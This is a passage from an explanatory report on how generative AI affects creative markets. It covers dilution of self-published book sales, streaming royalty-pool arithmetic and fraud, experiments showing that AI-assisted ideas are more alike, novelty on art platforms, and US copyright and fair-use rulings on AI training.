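Other results suggest dilution but don't settle the matter. Books without AI text held about 88 percent of the top 25 places among the sampled titles in genres and months where AI books were rare, and about 63 percent where they were most common. Part of that difference arises simply because more AI books were available to fill the 25 places. The lead of books without AI text was also about 8 points smaller in genres where more titles were available through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's reading subscription. This fits with AI books competing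 with other books for the same subscribers' reading. But the comparison covers only a handful of genres, and the sales data don't separate subscription reading from purchases.

One of the five largest publishers supplied the sales data under an agreement that prevents their release, so outsiders can't check the calculations. Big publishers also have an interest in the answer, because evidence of dilution may help copyright owners in court. The data are still the most detailed on this question, and Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational. The data support the view that a typical self-published novel written without AI earned less at launch in 2025 than in 2023, but give weaker support to the view that AI books caused most of the fall.

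### Where the two book studies still disagree

The studies find very different shares of AI books, mainly because they count different books. Reimers and Waldfogel include every release in every category, and count a book as AI if any part of its preview is AI-generated. Chakrabarty and colleagues cover only fiction and leave out books that hardly sold, which probably removes many AI titles. Counting light AI use as well would raise their share of AI titles from 20 to 37 percent.

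Differences in the samples also help explain why one study emphasises a gain and the other a loss. Someone who wants a guidebook to a small town may find that only AI-written ones exist, so these books enlarge the market without taking many sales from other authors. Romance readers already had thousands of novels to choose from, and reading an AI romance leaves them less time for others. Authors therefore lose more in romance, though buyers can gain in both markets.

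Reimers and Waldfogel find that average usage of human-written books stayed roughly constant from 2020 to 2025, which doesn't fit well with falling revenue for novels without AI text. Their average includes nonfiction and books that hardly sell, so it could hide a decline in popular fiction. They also had to estimate how many ratings recent books will have six years after release, based on the growth in ratings over two months in early 2026. Revenue can also fall faster than usage if authors cut their prices to compete. Following the same authors' total earnings from 2020 onwards could settle the question, but neither study does this.

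### Rare phrases from earlier books

Chakrabarty and colleagues also measured how much of the wording in successful novels had appeared in earlier books. To exclude stock phrases, they searched for expressions of at least five words that occur in no more than five volumes in Google Books and nowhere in a large snapshot of the web. They then calculated the share of each book's words that belong to at least one such expression.

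The 50 highest-revenue books with substantial AI text averaged 45.0 percent, compared with 37.7 percent for the top 50 with no AI text. Among the top 200 in each group, the gap was about 4 points. Both groups scored far above 200 novels that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes, which averaged 19.1 percent.

Examples from the AI books include comparing a nagging question to a circling vulture and a nervous stomach to a fish out of water. Krass takes the 45 percent score as a sign that "the degree of copying is high", but the score for books without AI text makes that doubtful. If more than a third of a human-written bestseller also consists of such expressions, most of the overlap probably comes from writers describing similar scenes in similar words. Chakrabarty and colleagues say their measure can't show that a book copied any particular title.

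The gap between AI and human bestsellers is also much smaller than the gap between popular and prize-listed fiction. Romances and thrillers reuse the same kinds of scene, so a sentence in one is more likely to match a sentence in another. The result is better evidence that AI novels rely somewhat more on genre conventions than that they copy individual authors.

Among the 200 top-earning AI books, those that earned ten times as much scored about 7.6 points higher on closeness to existing wording. Among the top 200 books without AI text, the increase was 1.1 points, which could easily be chance. This suggests that AI books sell better when they stay closer to existing wording. However, a difference this large between the two trends would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time, so the evidence that the two groups differ is weaker than it looks. The successful AI books might also have been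 edited more or written with models fine-tuned on popular novels, and either could affect both wording and sales.

### How a streaming service divides its money

Streaming services pay musicians from a shared pool, much like the book subscription described earlier, so a musician can lose income to AI songs without losing a single listener. As NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) explains, each service sets aside part of its subscription revenue and shares it out in proportion to plays:

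payment to a track = pool × (the track's streams ÷ all streams)

If a service has a monthly pool of $4 million and subscribers play 1 billion songs, each stream pays 0.4 cents. That is close to the rate in Paste's *10 biggest AI music artists have made $6.1 million*, which reports an estimate that Spotify's ten biggest AI acts earned about $2.38 million from 595 million streams. At 0.4 cents per stream, a musician who owns all the rights to her songs earns $4,000 from a million streams.

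Subscribers then stream AI songs an extra 10 million times in a month, and the royalty pool stays the same. The rate per stream falls to 0.396 cents, and the musician earns $3,960. Each added stream lowers every other track's share slightly, and together they reduce her income by about 1 percent.

If the AI songs instead replaced 10 million plays of human-made songs, the rate would stay at 0.4 cents per play. The musicians who lost those plays would together earn $40,000 less, and other musicians would earn the same as before. Human musicians as a group lose about the same amount either way, but extra listening spreads the loss evenly, while substitution concentrates it on those who make the kind of music that AI replaces, such as quiet background tracks.

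The extra AI songs would leave the musician no worse off only if they attracted enough new subscribers to increase the pool by 1 percent, or $40,000.

Uploads don't appear anywhere in the formula. A million AI songs that nobody plays take nothing from the pool.

### Uploads and listening

Deezer, a French streaming service, reported receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by October 2026, according to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. It had reported about 75,000 in April. But AI tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of its streams. Apple Music first gave comparable figures in April 2026, and Alston (2026), in *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*, reported nearly the same ones in August.

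| Who reported it | Date | Fully AI share of new music | Fully AI share of listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | October 2026 | More than half on peak days | 1–3% |
| Apple Music | August 2026 | More than a third | Less than 0.5% |
| SubmitHub | July 2026 | 23.2% | Not measured |

SubmitHub, a music promotion platform, ran its detector on more than a million songs released in July. *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds* (Kielty, 2026) reports that, in addition to the fully AI-generated songs, 15.3 percent contained AI elements that people had modified. SubmitHub's share of fully AI songs is lower than Deezer's or Apple's, perhaps because it analysed different songs or because its detector works differently. By all three estimates, AI now produces a large part of new music.

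People who infer lost income from upload figures greatly exaggerate the loss. Krystle Delgado, an entertainment lawyer and musician, pointed to the tens of thousands of AI tracks arriving on streaming services and told NPR that AI music would "drown out" human music "by simple math". She is right that AI and human songs share one royalty pool. The table applies the earlier formula to the musician with a million streams, assuming that AI streams add to existing listening.

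| AI share of paid streams | Where the figure comes from | Musician's monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No AI music | $4,000 |
| 0.5% | Upper limit at Apple Music | $3,980 |
| 3% | Top of Deezer's range | $3,880 |
| 50% | Deezer's uploads, if people played AI songs as often as others | $2,000 |

She loses between nothing and about $120 a month at the current shares, before allowing for fraud. The 50 percent row would be realistic only if an AI track drew as many plays as a human one.

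### Fake listeners

Fraudsters upload many AI tracks to collect money from the streaming royalty pool through fake plays. A fraudster who plays one song a million times is easy to catch, but spreading those plays over 100,000 songs gives each song only ten, which looks normal for an obscure song. AI lowers the cost of this because the fraudster no longer needs anyone to write or record the songs. The law firm Venable (2026) describes a North Carolina musician who admitted in 2026 to streaming fraud that used hundreds of thousands of AI-made songs.

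Deezer found that up to 85 percent of the streams of fully AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, and it says it excludes fake streams from royalty payments when it detects them. At most 30 of every 1,000 streams on Deezer are of AI tracks, and if that fraud rate still holds, about 4 or 5 of those 30 would earn royalties. AI tracks would then receive less than 0.5 percent of the royalty pool, and the musician in the example would lose about $18 a month instead of $120.

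This estimate depends on the service catching the fraud. Undetected fake plays dilute the royalty pool just as real ones do, and they bring in few or no new subscribers. According to 9to5Mac, Apple says it excluded about 2 billion manipulated streams of all kinds in 2025 and returned the royalties to its pool. At the example's 0.4 cents a stream, those royalties would have been about $8 million.

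The platforms also partly control how much real listening AI songs get. Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists. Apple removes an AI song when most of its plays come from manipulation. AI songs could get a higher share of listening on a service that recommended them as freely as other songs, so the low share doesn't prove that people dislike AI music.

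### How far the listening figures can mislead

AI music reaches many people even though it makes up a tiny share of listening. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57 percent of the more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI track in their playlists. In the accompanying survey, which covered a different group, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none. One AI track in a library of several hundred songs adds little to AI's share of listening, but the two figures together suggest that many people choose or accept such songs without knowing what they are.

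The figures for music and books also have different denominators. AI books' 20 percent share of copies sold in 2026 applies only to self-published fiction released since 2023. Apple's figure of less than 0.5 percent covers all listening, including songs from decades ago. If music released in the past year made up a tenth of all streams, and AI tracks made up 0.5 percent, all of them released in that year, then AI tracks would account for 5 percent of listening to recent music. A new songwriter competing with other recent releases could then face ten times as much AI competition as the overall figure suggests, although the loss from the shared pool would be the same.

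The platforms count a track as AI only if it is fully AI-generated and their tools detect it. A song with an AI backing track and a human singer would count as human music, even if the AI replaced a day's work for a session guitarist. Lost commissions are a larger gap in these statistics, because an advertiser who generates a jingle instead of hiring a composer adds no streams. The study of China's illustration market found large effects on commissions, and something similar could be happening in music.

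Deezer cites a study by CISAC, the international confederation of royalty-collecting societies, which predicts that nearly 25 percent of music creators' revenues, or up to €4 billion, will be at risk by 2028. If the whole loss came from AI tracks taking a share of a fixed pool of streaming revenue, they would need about a quarter of paid streams, at least 50 times their current share of listening on Apple Music. Growth that large in two years would be extraordinary, so the forecast is easier to believe if much of the loss comes from commissions and other work outside streaming.

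A few AI acts already earn a good living, according to estimates reported by Paste from Kapwing, a company that sells AI editing tools. Kapwing estimates that a blues act called Enlly Blue earned about $380,000 from more than 95 million Spotify streams. The ten biggest AI acts on YouTube earned an estimated $3.7 million, though Kapwing includes a creator who says she makes her music with ordinary production equipment. The $2.38 million on Spotify would be a small loss if it were spread across all the musicians who share the royalty pool.

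No causal study of AI's effect on musicians' incomes appears to exist. Reimers and Waldfogel reviewed the research on AI in creative markets in May 2026 and noted that it had focused on images so far. The platforms' statements show how much AI music people play, but not what they would have played instead or whether musicians have changed how much they release.

Deezer's decision to drop AI tracks from its recommendations in 2025 might make such a study possible. Researchers could use difference-in-differences to compare how the same human musicians' streams changed on Deezer and on services that still recommended AI tracks. They would have to focus on genres where AI songs are common, since an effect of half a percent would be hard to detect across all music. Deezer also plans to let users hide AI music from search results before the end of 2026. Comparing people who switch the filter on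 with people who don't would be less informative, because those who choose it probably already played little AI music.

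## Whether AI-assisted work is more alike, and whether novelty is still rewarded

Sales and streaming figures show how many AI works reach buyers, but not how much those works resemble one another. If they are very similar, unusual work becomes rarer, and by the scarcity argument its makers should earn more, but only if buyers notice the difference and will pay for it. Researchers know much more about how AI affects the variety of work people make than about what buyers pay for unusual work.

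### Measuring likeness

Most experiments on this question use software that turns each story, idea or picture into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Works with similar content get similar lists. The similarity of two works, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists drawn as arrows. Identical works score 1, and unrelated works usually score close to 0.

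Some researchers compare each work with every other work in its group and average the similarity scores. Others compare each work with an average of all the works in the group, which gives higher scores because individual quirks cancel out. In a large group where the average pair scores 0.25, a typical work scores about 0.5 against the group's average. Comparing raw scores from different studies therefore tells us little. The useful number is the gap between two groups that the same researchers measured in the same way.

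### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults. A third wrote without AI, a third could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that AI had played any part.

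Readers rated the stories from the five-idea group 8 percent higher than the unaided ones for novelty and 9 percent higher for usefulness, meaning how suitable and publishable a story was. The gains were about 0.3 and 0.5 points on a nine-point scale. Almost all the benefit went to the less creative writers, as measured by a test that asked for ten words as different from one another as possible. The most creative writers did well with or without AI.

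The AI-assisted stories were also more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, their similarity to the rest of their group was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than that of the unaided stories. This increase is roughly a tenth of the range the unaided stories covered, which was about 8 points. Access to five ideas instead of one made little difference. Writers seem to have stayed close to GPT-4's suggestions, since their stories resembled its ideas about 5 percent more than the unaided stories did.

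*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People who worked with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on creativity than people who worked alone, but 0.86 standard deviations lower on the diversity of their ideas. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user scores higher than about 61 percent of unaided people on creativity and lower than about 80 percent of them on diversity. Only a minority of the studies measured diversity, so that estimate is based on less evidence.

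### The same product ideas again and again

Commercial ideas show the same trade-off. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) started with 200 product ideas from a 2021 business-school course, before students could use chatbots. Each was for a product that college students might buy for $50 or less. The researchers had GPT-4 produce 200 more ideas, half after seeing six successful ones from earlier classes. College-age Americans rated how likely they were to buy each product, and a separate group rated how novel it was.

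| | Students | GPT-4 without examples | GPT-4 with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Average purchase intent | 40.4% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| Ideas among the 40 most wanted | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Average novelty rating | 40.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% |
| Average similarity between ideas | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

GPT-4's ideas were individually only slightly less novel than the students', but as a set they were much more alike. They were also rated higher, but not because of their writing style, since the students' ideas did no better after GPT-4 rewrote them in its own style. When a language model rewrote all 400 ideas, at least 80 percent of the gap in similarity remained, so the similarity came mainly from repeated subjects rather than a shared style.

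The GPT-4 version in this comparison dates from March 2023, and most of the later models that Terwiesch and colleagues tested produced more varied ideas. On a scale where a higher score means more variety, the students scored 0.77, the old GPT-4 scored 0.59 and GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) scored 0.76. A mixture of ideas from four companies' models did about as well as the students. But o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, scored only 0.50 because it kept proposing desk organisers.

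These scores probably overstate the variety of the models' ideas, because each model wrote its ideas in batches of 100 and could avoid repeating itself within a batch. Creators in real markets work separately, each asking for a few ideas without seeing what the model gave others. When Terwiesch and colleagues imitated this by asking for one idea per session, variety fell sharply.

Stronger models still give answers that are more alike than people's. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (Azad and Baten, 2026) found this with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on short stories, smartphone slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects. Changing the models' settings made their answers more varied, as did prompts that gave the model a different personality each time.

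Azad and Baten also propose a formula for what this likeness costs a creator who uses the same model as others:

lost value = γ × (1 − e^(−X × Δ))

γ is the value to the creator of being distinctive, X is the number of other people using the model for the same task, and Δ is how much more two of the model's works overlap than two human works do. Suppose distinctiveness is worth $1,000 and Δ is 0.01, which is close to the gap in overlap between GPT-4 Turbo's product ideas and the students'. The creator loses about $95 if 10 other people use the model, $632 if 100 do, and nearly all of the $1,000 if 1,000 do. If the model saves the creator $400 of work, using it is worthwhile only if fewer than about 50 others use it too.

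Creators who avoid the model lose nothing in this theory, so original work becomes relatively more rewarding as AI spreads. But the theory leaves out any customers that cheap AI works take from human creators. The formula also implies, oddly, that users lose nothing if the model exactly matches human variety but eventually lose everything if it falls slightly short. Most importantly, the theory assumes a value for γ rather than measuring it. If buyers don't care whether a work is distinctive, γ is zero and nobody loses anything by making similar work.

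### Paying people to be original

Participants in most of these experiments had little reason to stand out, but Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, offered some of theirs bonuses for originality. In one experiment, 200 people wrote a short story of 250 to 350 words, and in another, 400 people wrote a sales pitch for a digital camera. Half could use a chatbot, GPT5-Mini, as they liked. Separately, half competed for bonuses that went only to the most original entries, while the other half earned a bonus if their writing met a quality standard.

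AI still made the texts more alike. Jo and Raghavan used seven embedding models to compare texts written with and without the chatbot, under both kinds of bonus in both experiments. In 19 of these 28 comparisons, the chatbot users' texts were significantly more similar to one another.

The originality bonus offset part of the loss of variety among chatbot users. Among those writing camera pitches, the users who competed on originality wrote more varied texts than those who aimed for quality, by six of the seven measures. The differences for stories were mostly in the same direction but could have been due to chance. Even with the bonus, chatbot users' texts were less varied than those of people who wrote alone.

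The extra variety seems to have come from the writers' own editing. Most participants who had the chatbot asked it for a complete draft at some point, and the first drafts were much more alike than the final texts. Many of the stories began with the narrator waking up somewhere. In the pitches, about 87 percent of the typical participant's wording came from the chatbot when they competed on quality, compared with 67 percent when they competed on originality. Story writers who competed on originality spent up to 50 percent more time on their prompts, without a matching gain in variety. People with more AI experience copied more of the chatbot's text.

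A language model rated the originality group's texts slightly lower on quality. But among texts with the same quality score, those from the originality group were usually still more varied, so lower quality does not fully explain the variety.

The originality bonus was a contest that few could win, while anyone who met the standard could earn the quality bonus, so competition itself may have led people to try harder to make their work different. Still, the result suggests that how alike AI-assisted work becomes depends partly on what the market rewards. AI users would edit more in a market that rewards unusual work than in one that rewards polish.

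Rewarding originality may do little if people can't tell what is common. Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026), in *One Tool, One Taste*, studied 73 websites that graduate students made for a course by prompting an AI tool, usually Lovable. Each student worked for a different real business, from taco trucks to wedding photographers, and the grading rewarded designs that avoided "generic AI aesthetics". Image-recognition software scored the similarity of every pair of homepages out of 100. The average pair scored 23, but the typical site scored 49 with its closest match. The most similar pair, two computer consultancies, scored 86.

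Boussioux and colleagues estimate that the 73 sites have only as much variety as about 6 to 12 equally common, completely distinct designs. Their main estimate, 12, is less dramatic than it sounds, because the same method would have counted only about 15 designs if every pair of sites had been equally different, scoring the average of 23. The study also has no comparison group of sites that people built without AI, and research it cites found web pages becoming more alike from 2007 onwards.

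The students who built the most typical sites were about as satisfied with them as those who built the most unusual ones. When nine students recorded themselves at work and commented aloud on the results, only 3.4 percent of their 440 judgements mentioned originality. Mikeda (2026) suggests in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* that this is because people can easily see whether a result is well made but cannot tell from the screen whether someone else would have got nearly the same thing. Professional creators see their rivals' work and their own sales, so they may notice such similarities sooner.

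### New ideas on an art platform

Data from an art-sharing website give some evidence of how audiences respond to novelty. In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, Zhou and Lee (2024) analysed more than 4 million works by over 50,000 of the site's users. They could identify about 5,800 of these users as adopters of AI image tools, and used difference-in-differences to compare them with other artists over time.

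The study measured the novelty of a picture's content by having software describe the picture in words, turning the description into an embedding, and calculating its distance (one minus similarity) from the embeddings of earlier pictures' descriptions. A picture's average novelty is its average distance from the earlier pictures, and its peak novelty is its largest distance from any of them. The study measured visual novelty the same way, using features such as colour and texture instead of words.

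After artists adopted AI, the average content novelty of their pictures fell, while peak content novelty rose slightly. Both average and peak visual novelty fell. Zhou and Lee conclude that AI widens the range of ideas but uses it inefficiently, with a few pictures having more unusual subjects and many more clustering around familiar ones.

This measure can count imitation as novelty, because a close copy of one strange earlier picture would still be far from most earlier pictures. The results therefore show how unusual a picture's subject is, not who thought of it first.

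Six months after adoption, about 3 percent of views of the adopters' work led to a favourite, up from 2 percent before. So the average picture became less novel but better liked. Among adopters, those who explored more novel subjects tended to earn more favourites per view, while artists whose work was already visually unusual sometimes lost favourites when they pushed the look further. These are correlations, and a talented artist may both have better ideas and attract more admirers.

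Favourites were also spread a little more evenly among adopters. Zhou and Lee measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same number and 1 when one person gets them all. It was 0.794 for adopters, 0.807 for artists who never adopted AI and 0.824 for those who had not yet adopted it. The gap between adopters and never-adopters could be due to chance, and a figure near 0.8 still means a few artists get most of the favourites.

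Favourites don't measure income, and neither study tracked what artists earned. Approval for AI users can also rise while approval for everyone else falls, as it did for human illustrators on Pixiv.

### Who finds the new ideas

Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, followed 31,076 digital artists from August 2021 to December 2023 to find out whose pictures went beyond all earlier ones. They represented each picture as a point on a five-dimensional map of ideas. The frontier is the set of outermost points, the ones a rubber band would touch if the map were flat and the band were stretched around it. The map starts with more than 21,000 descriptions of fine-art paintings, so an artist can't reach the frontier with a subject that painters had already covered.

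The AI users' frontier began to grow faster than other artists' after Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in October 2022. Over the whole period after the first major image generator, Midjourney, appeared, AI users contributed about 2 percent more frontier pictures than other artists, but they also made almost twice as many pictures. When Zhou and colleagues cut the AI users' output to match the other artists', the AI users had about 2 percent fewer frontier pictures. AI helped because it allowed more attempts, though the typical attempt was less adventurous.

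This fits Waldfogel's argument that cheap production is useful because it allows more tries. It is less encouraging for the individual creator, who may have to produce far more work to get slightly more new ideas.

AI also changed who made the discoveries. Before the generators arrived, the top tenth of contributors among artists who later used AI made about 35 percent of that group's frontier pictures. Their share rose after Midjourney's release, then fell to about 23 percent by late 2023 as more people made an occasional discovery. Among artists who didn't use AI, the top tenth's share stayed above 30 percent.

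Most of the artists on the site were hobbyists. A frontier picture is unusual but not necessarily good. The method also misses new combinations of familiar ideas, because a picture that combines two known subjects can lie inside the band. In *The Variance Paradox*, Ghafouri (2025) argues that AI may eventually help most with such combinations. As AI makes work in different fields more alike, Ghafouri suggests, ideas may move between them more easily, provided people select and rework the model's output. The paper supports this with historical parallels, such as the printing press, and offers no new data.

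### What buyers do with novelty

In the product-idea study, novelty ratings had almost no connection with purchase intent. The correlation was −0.08, which could easily be due to chance. Students' ideas also appealed less to buyers the more they differed from GPT-4's. Purchase intent was about 3 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in an idea's distance from the nearest GPT-4 idea. Terwiesch and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 produces commercially plausible ideas, while people explore stranger ones that buyers often don't want.

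The best ideas matter more than the average one, because a company makes only a few of the products it considers. GPT-4 did even better among the best ideas, producing 35 of the 40 that potential buyers most wanted. However, they were rating short descriptions, and nobody had to build or buy anything.

The reward for novelty may depend on how often people see a work. Boussioux and colleagues cite research finding that people like typical designs more at first sight, and that such designs can sell better, while repeated viewing favours unusual ones. If that holds generally, an advertiser who wants a stranger to click once has little reason to pay for a new style, but a company whose packaging sits in people's kitchens for years might have reason to. The top-earning AI novels are closer to the advertiser's case, since those with wording more like existing text earned more.

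### Whether it matters that a person made it

Novelty and human origin are different selling points, since an artist can use AI to invent a new style or paint by hand in a very popular one.

After rating the stories in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, readers learned which writers had received AI ideas. They judged that those writers had at least 25 percent less claim to ownership of their stories, but most still thought that using AI was ethical and that the result was a creative act. Writers may also feel less ownership of work they do with AI. Mikeda describes an experiment in which people gave themselves 48 percent of the responsibility for ideas they developed with ChatGPT, compared with 64 percent for ideas they developed without it.

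Readers may give a writer less credit for a story and still buy it. The research on AI songs mentioned earlier comes closer to measuring demand, because listeners changed their preferences after learning that AI had made the music. But a listener who reports a lower opinion of a song may still keep it in a playlist.

*Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity* (2026) found that adding a person's idea to a basic prompt made AI pictures more creative, almost as creative as drawings by people who weren't artists. This suggests that someone who supplies only the idea still contributes something viewers value, though a buyer would have no way of seeing that contribution.

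People often can't tell AI work from human work without a label. *Development and validation of an AI-generated real-world object stimuli set* (2026) cites three studies that found people are poor at telling AI images from real ones. Readers in blind tests preferred imitations written by fine-tuned models to those written by humans, and many of Deezer's new users had AI songs in their playlists, probably often without knowing it.

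That makes a premium for human work hard to collect. Suppose a buyer would pay $100 for an illustration by a person and $40 for an AI one, but can't tell them apart. If half the illustrations on sale are AI-made, a sensible buyer offers at most $70, so reliable proof of human origin is worth up to $30 a picture to the illustrator. If nine in ten are AI-made, the offer falls to $46 and proof is worth up to $54. Proof becomes more valuable as AI works spread, which may be why some artists in the survey by Jiang and colleagues had begun recording themselves at work. Recording takes time, though, and it only helps artists whose buyers care whether a person made the work.

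The stock-image platform is a rare source of data on purchases where AI works were labeled and cost the same as human-made ones. Sales of human-made images still fell by about a third, though people buying art for their homes might care more about who made it than stock-image buyers do.

Novels without AI text earn more revenue at launch, but this probably has more to do with who writes them than with what readers will pay for human authorship, since readers often don't know which books contain AI text.

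Surveys, blind tests and sales can produce different results for the same product. Suppose 100 shoppers are choosing between an illustrator's poster for $50 and an AI poster for $20. In a survey, 70 say they prefer human-made art. When they see the posters without labels or prices, 45 pick the illustrator's. In the shop, 15 buy it, so the illustrator earns $750, compared with $3,500 if all 70 had bought it. All three results can be accurate because each measures something different.

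### Scarcer, better liked, better paid

Arguments about originality often move from the claim that AI makes novelty scarcer to the claims that people prefer novel work and then that it pays better. The evidence for each claim is different.

There is strong evidence, across many models and several ways of measuring, that AI-assisted writing and product ideas are more alike. Novel works therefore make up a smaller share of what people produce, but their total number can still rise. On the art platform, AI users made so many more pictures that they also produced slightly more frontier ones. Buyers looking for something new may have more novel works to choose from, but also more works to search through.

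Whether people prefer novelty depends on what they are judging. Artists who explored new subjects with AI earned more favourites, but viewers also preferred the pictures adopters made with AI to their earlier work, even though the AI-assisted pictures were less novel on average. In the product study, novelty made no clear difference to what people said they would buy.

None of the novelty studies in this section measured what creators earned, so they don't test the claim that novelty now pays better. The closest evidence points slightly the other way, towards familiar products and wording.

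The return to originality also depends on who can collect a premium. In the earlier example with a one-month lead, the originator of a style netted $5,000 and the imitator $12,800. If buyers start paying more for the new style, the imitator's revenue rises too, and both would need about 70 percent more revenue before originality paid as well as imitation. If buyers pay extra only for the originator's work, an increase of about 31 percent is enough, so a creator gains more from being known as the source of a style than from a general taste for new ones.

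## Who can charge for a style: copyright and licensing

Creators may be able to charge more if buyers recognise them as the source of a style. Making imitators pay is much harder, because copyright covers expression, such as a work's wording, drawing or characters, but not style. American courts ask whether a new work is substantially similar to the protected parts of an old one. According to *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, most AI output isn't, because models mostly recombine patterns from many works.

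Some creators can still sue because the law protects what is distinctive about their work. Disney and NBCUniversal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of their characters, which copyright protects. An illustrator known for unusual colours and a way of drawing faces has no copyright claim to that style. Singers have a little more protection. In 1988 an American appeals court let Bette Midler sue Ford under state law, not copyright, over an advert in which one of her former backing singers imitated her voice.

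### Imitations that anyone may copy

American copyright also requires a human author. The US Copyright Office said in January 2025 that it would not protect material whose expressive elements a machine had determined, and that a prompt alone usually doesn't make someone the author. A federal appeals court agreed that a machine can't be an author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. People can still own what they add, and the Office registered the picture *A Single Piece of American Cheese* because a person had selected and arranged its AI-generated parts. Some other countries protect more machine-made work. British law, for instance, gives the copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements for creating it.

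In the United States, then, a seller of purely AI-made imitations can't stop others from copying them. In the earlier example with a one-month lead time, the originator netted $5,000 and the imitator $12,800. If a rival copied the imitator's pictures a month later and took half the imitator's earnings, the imitator would net $6,200, only slightly more than the originator.

The real effect is probably smaller. A rival can generate a new imitation almost as cheaply as it can copy an existing one, and often can't tell which parts of a picture a person made. The extra copies may also take sales from the originator. The rule applies to originators too, so someone who invents a style but lets a model make the finished pictures may be unable to stop even exact copies of them.

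### Suing over the training

Since creators can rarely sue over a model's output, most American lawsuits concern an earlier step, in which the AI company copied their works to train the model. The companies reply that this is fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) lists the four factors that courts weigh:

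- the purpose of the use, including whether it is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new with a different purpose
- the nature of the copied work
- how much of the work the copier used
- the effect on the market for the work, or on its value

The fourth fair-use factor clearly covers a copy that people buy instead of the original. The dilution theory extends it to competing works that copy nothing. The Copyright Office made this argument in its May 2025 report, reasoning that the law refers to any effect on the potential market. It added that output resembling the training works only in style could also cause harm, though it admitted that this was "uncharted territory". The report doesn't bind judges. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) notes that the Office expected some training uses to qualify as fair and others not to.

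Even if courts accept the dilution argument, creators would be charging for the copying of their works during training, not for their style. A company that trained only on works it had licensed could flood the same market and owe nothing to anyone else.

### Two judges, two answers

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for using their books to train its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on 25 June 2025. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found the use highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm.

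The authors argued mainly that Llama could reproduce parts of their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria rejected both arguments. Llama would reproduce no more than 50 words from any of the books, and he thought the second argument was circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the law already entitles them to one. He considered dilution much more promising, but the authors barely raised it and offered no evidence for it, and Meta's expert had found no effect on their sales.

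Chhabria also thought dilution would harm some authors more than others. AI books would probably do little to Agatha Christie's sales, he wrote, but they could keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed or earning enough to keep writing. If he is right, the harm falls on new authors, who have few past sales to use as evidence of it.

The later data on self-published novels are the kind of evidence he found missing, but they would not settle such a case alone. A defendant can argue that AI books would have competed with the plaintiff's even if the models had been trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books. If a novelist's sales fell by 20 percent, and models trained that way would have caused a fall of 15 percent, the unlicensed training would account for only 5 percentage points. No study of book sales has made that comparison.

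Two days before Chhabria's ruling, Judge William Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, another case brought by authors, that training on their books was fair use. He compared their complaint about competing works to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competition. Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison, because a schoolchild can't turn out countless competing books in a fraction of the usual time. The judges disagree about whether the scale of the competition matters legally, and more sales data can't settle that.

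Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports that Alsup did not excuse Anthropic for keeping a library of pirated books. That part of the case led to a $1.5 billion settlement.

### Where dilution stands in late 2026

ROSS Intelligence copied Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law, to train a rival legal search engine. In the first federal appeals ruling on AI training, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that this was not fair use. But the case concerned direct competition, since ROSS advertised itself against Westlaw and some law firms switched to it.

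ROSS's system only returned passages from existing court opinions. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI, though lawyers expected others to test its reasoning in generative AI cases. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026), writing for a group that represents copyright owners, argues that the case's reasoning could hurt generative AI companies that claim fair use.

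The trial judge in that case had also counted harm to a market for AI training data, according to *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025). Chhabria rejected a similar argument in *Kadrey*. If other courts accept the argument, each new licensing deal will make it easier to argue that unlicensed training costs creators money, whether or not anyone can prove dilution.

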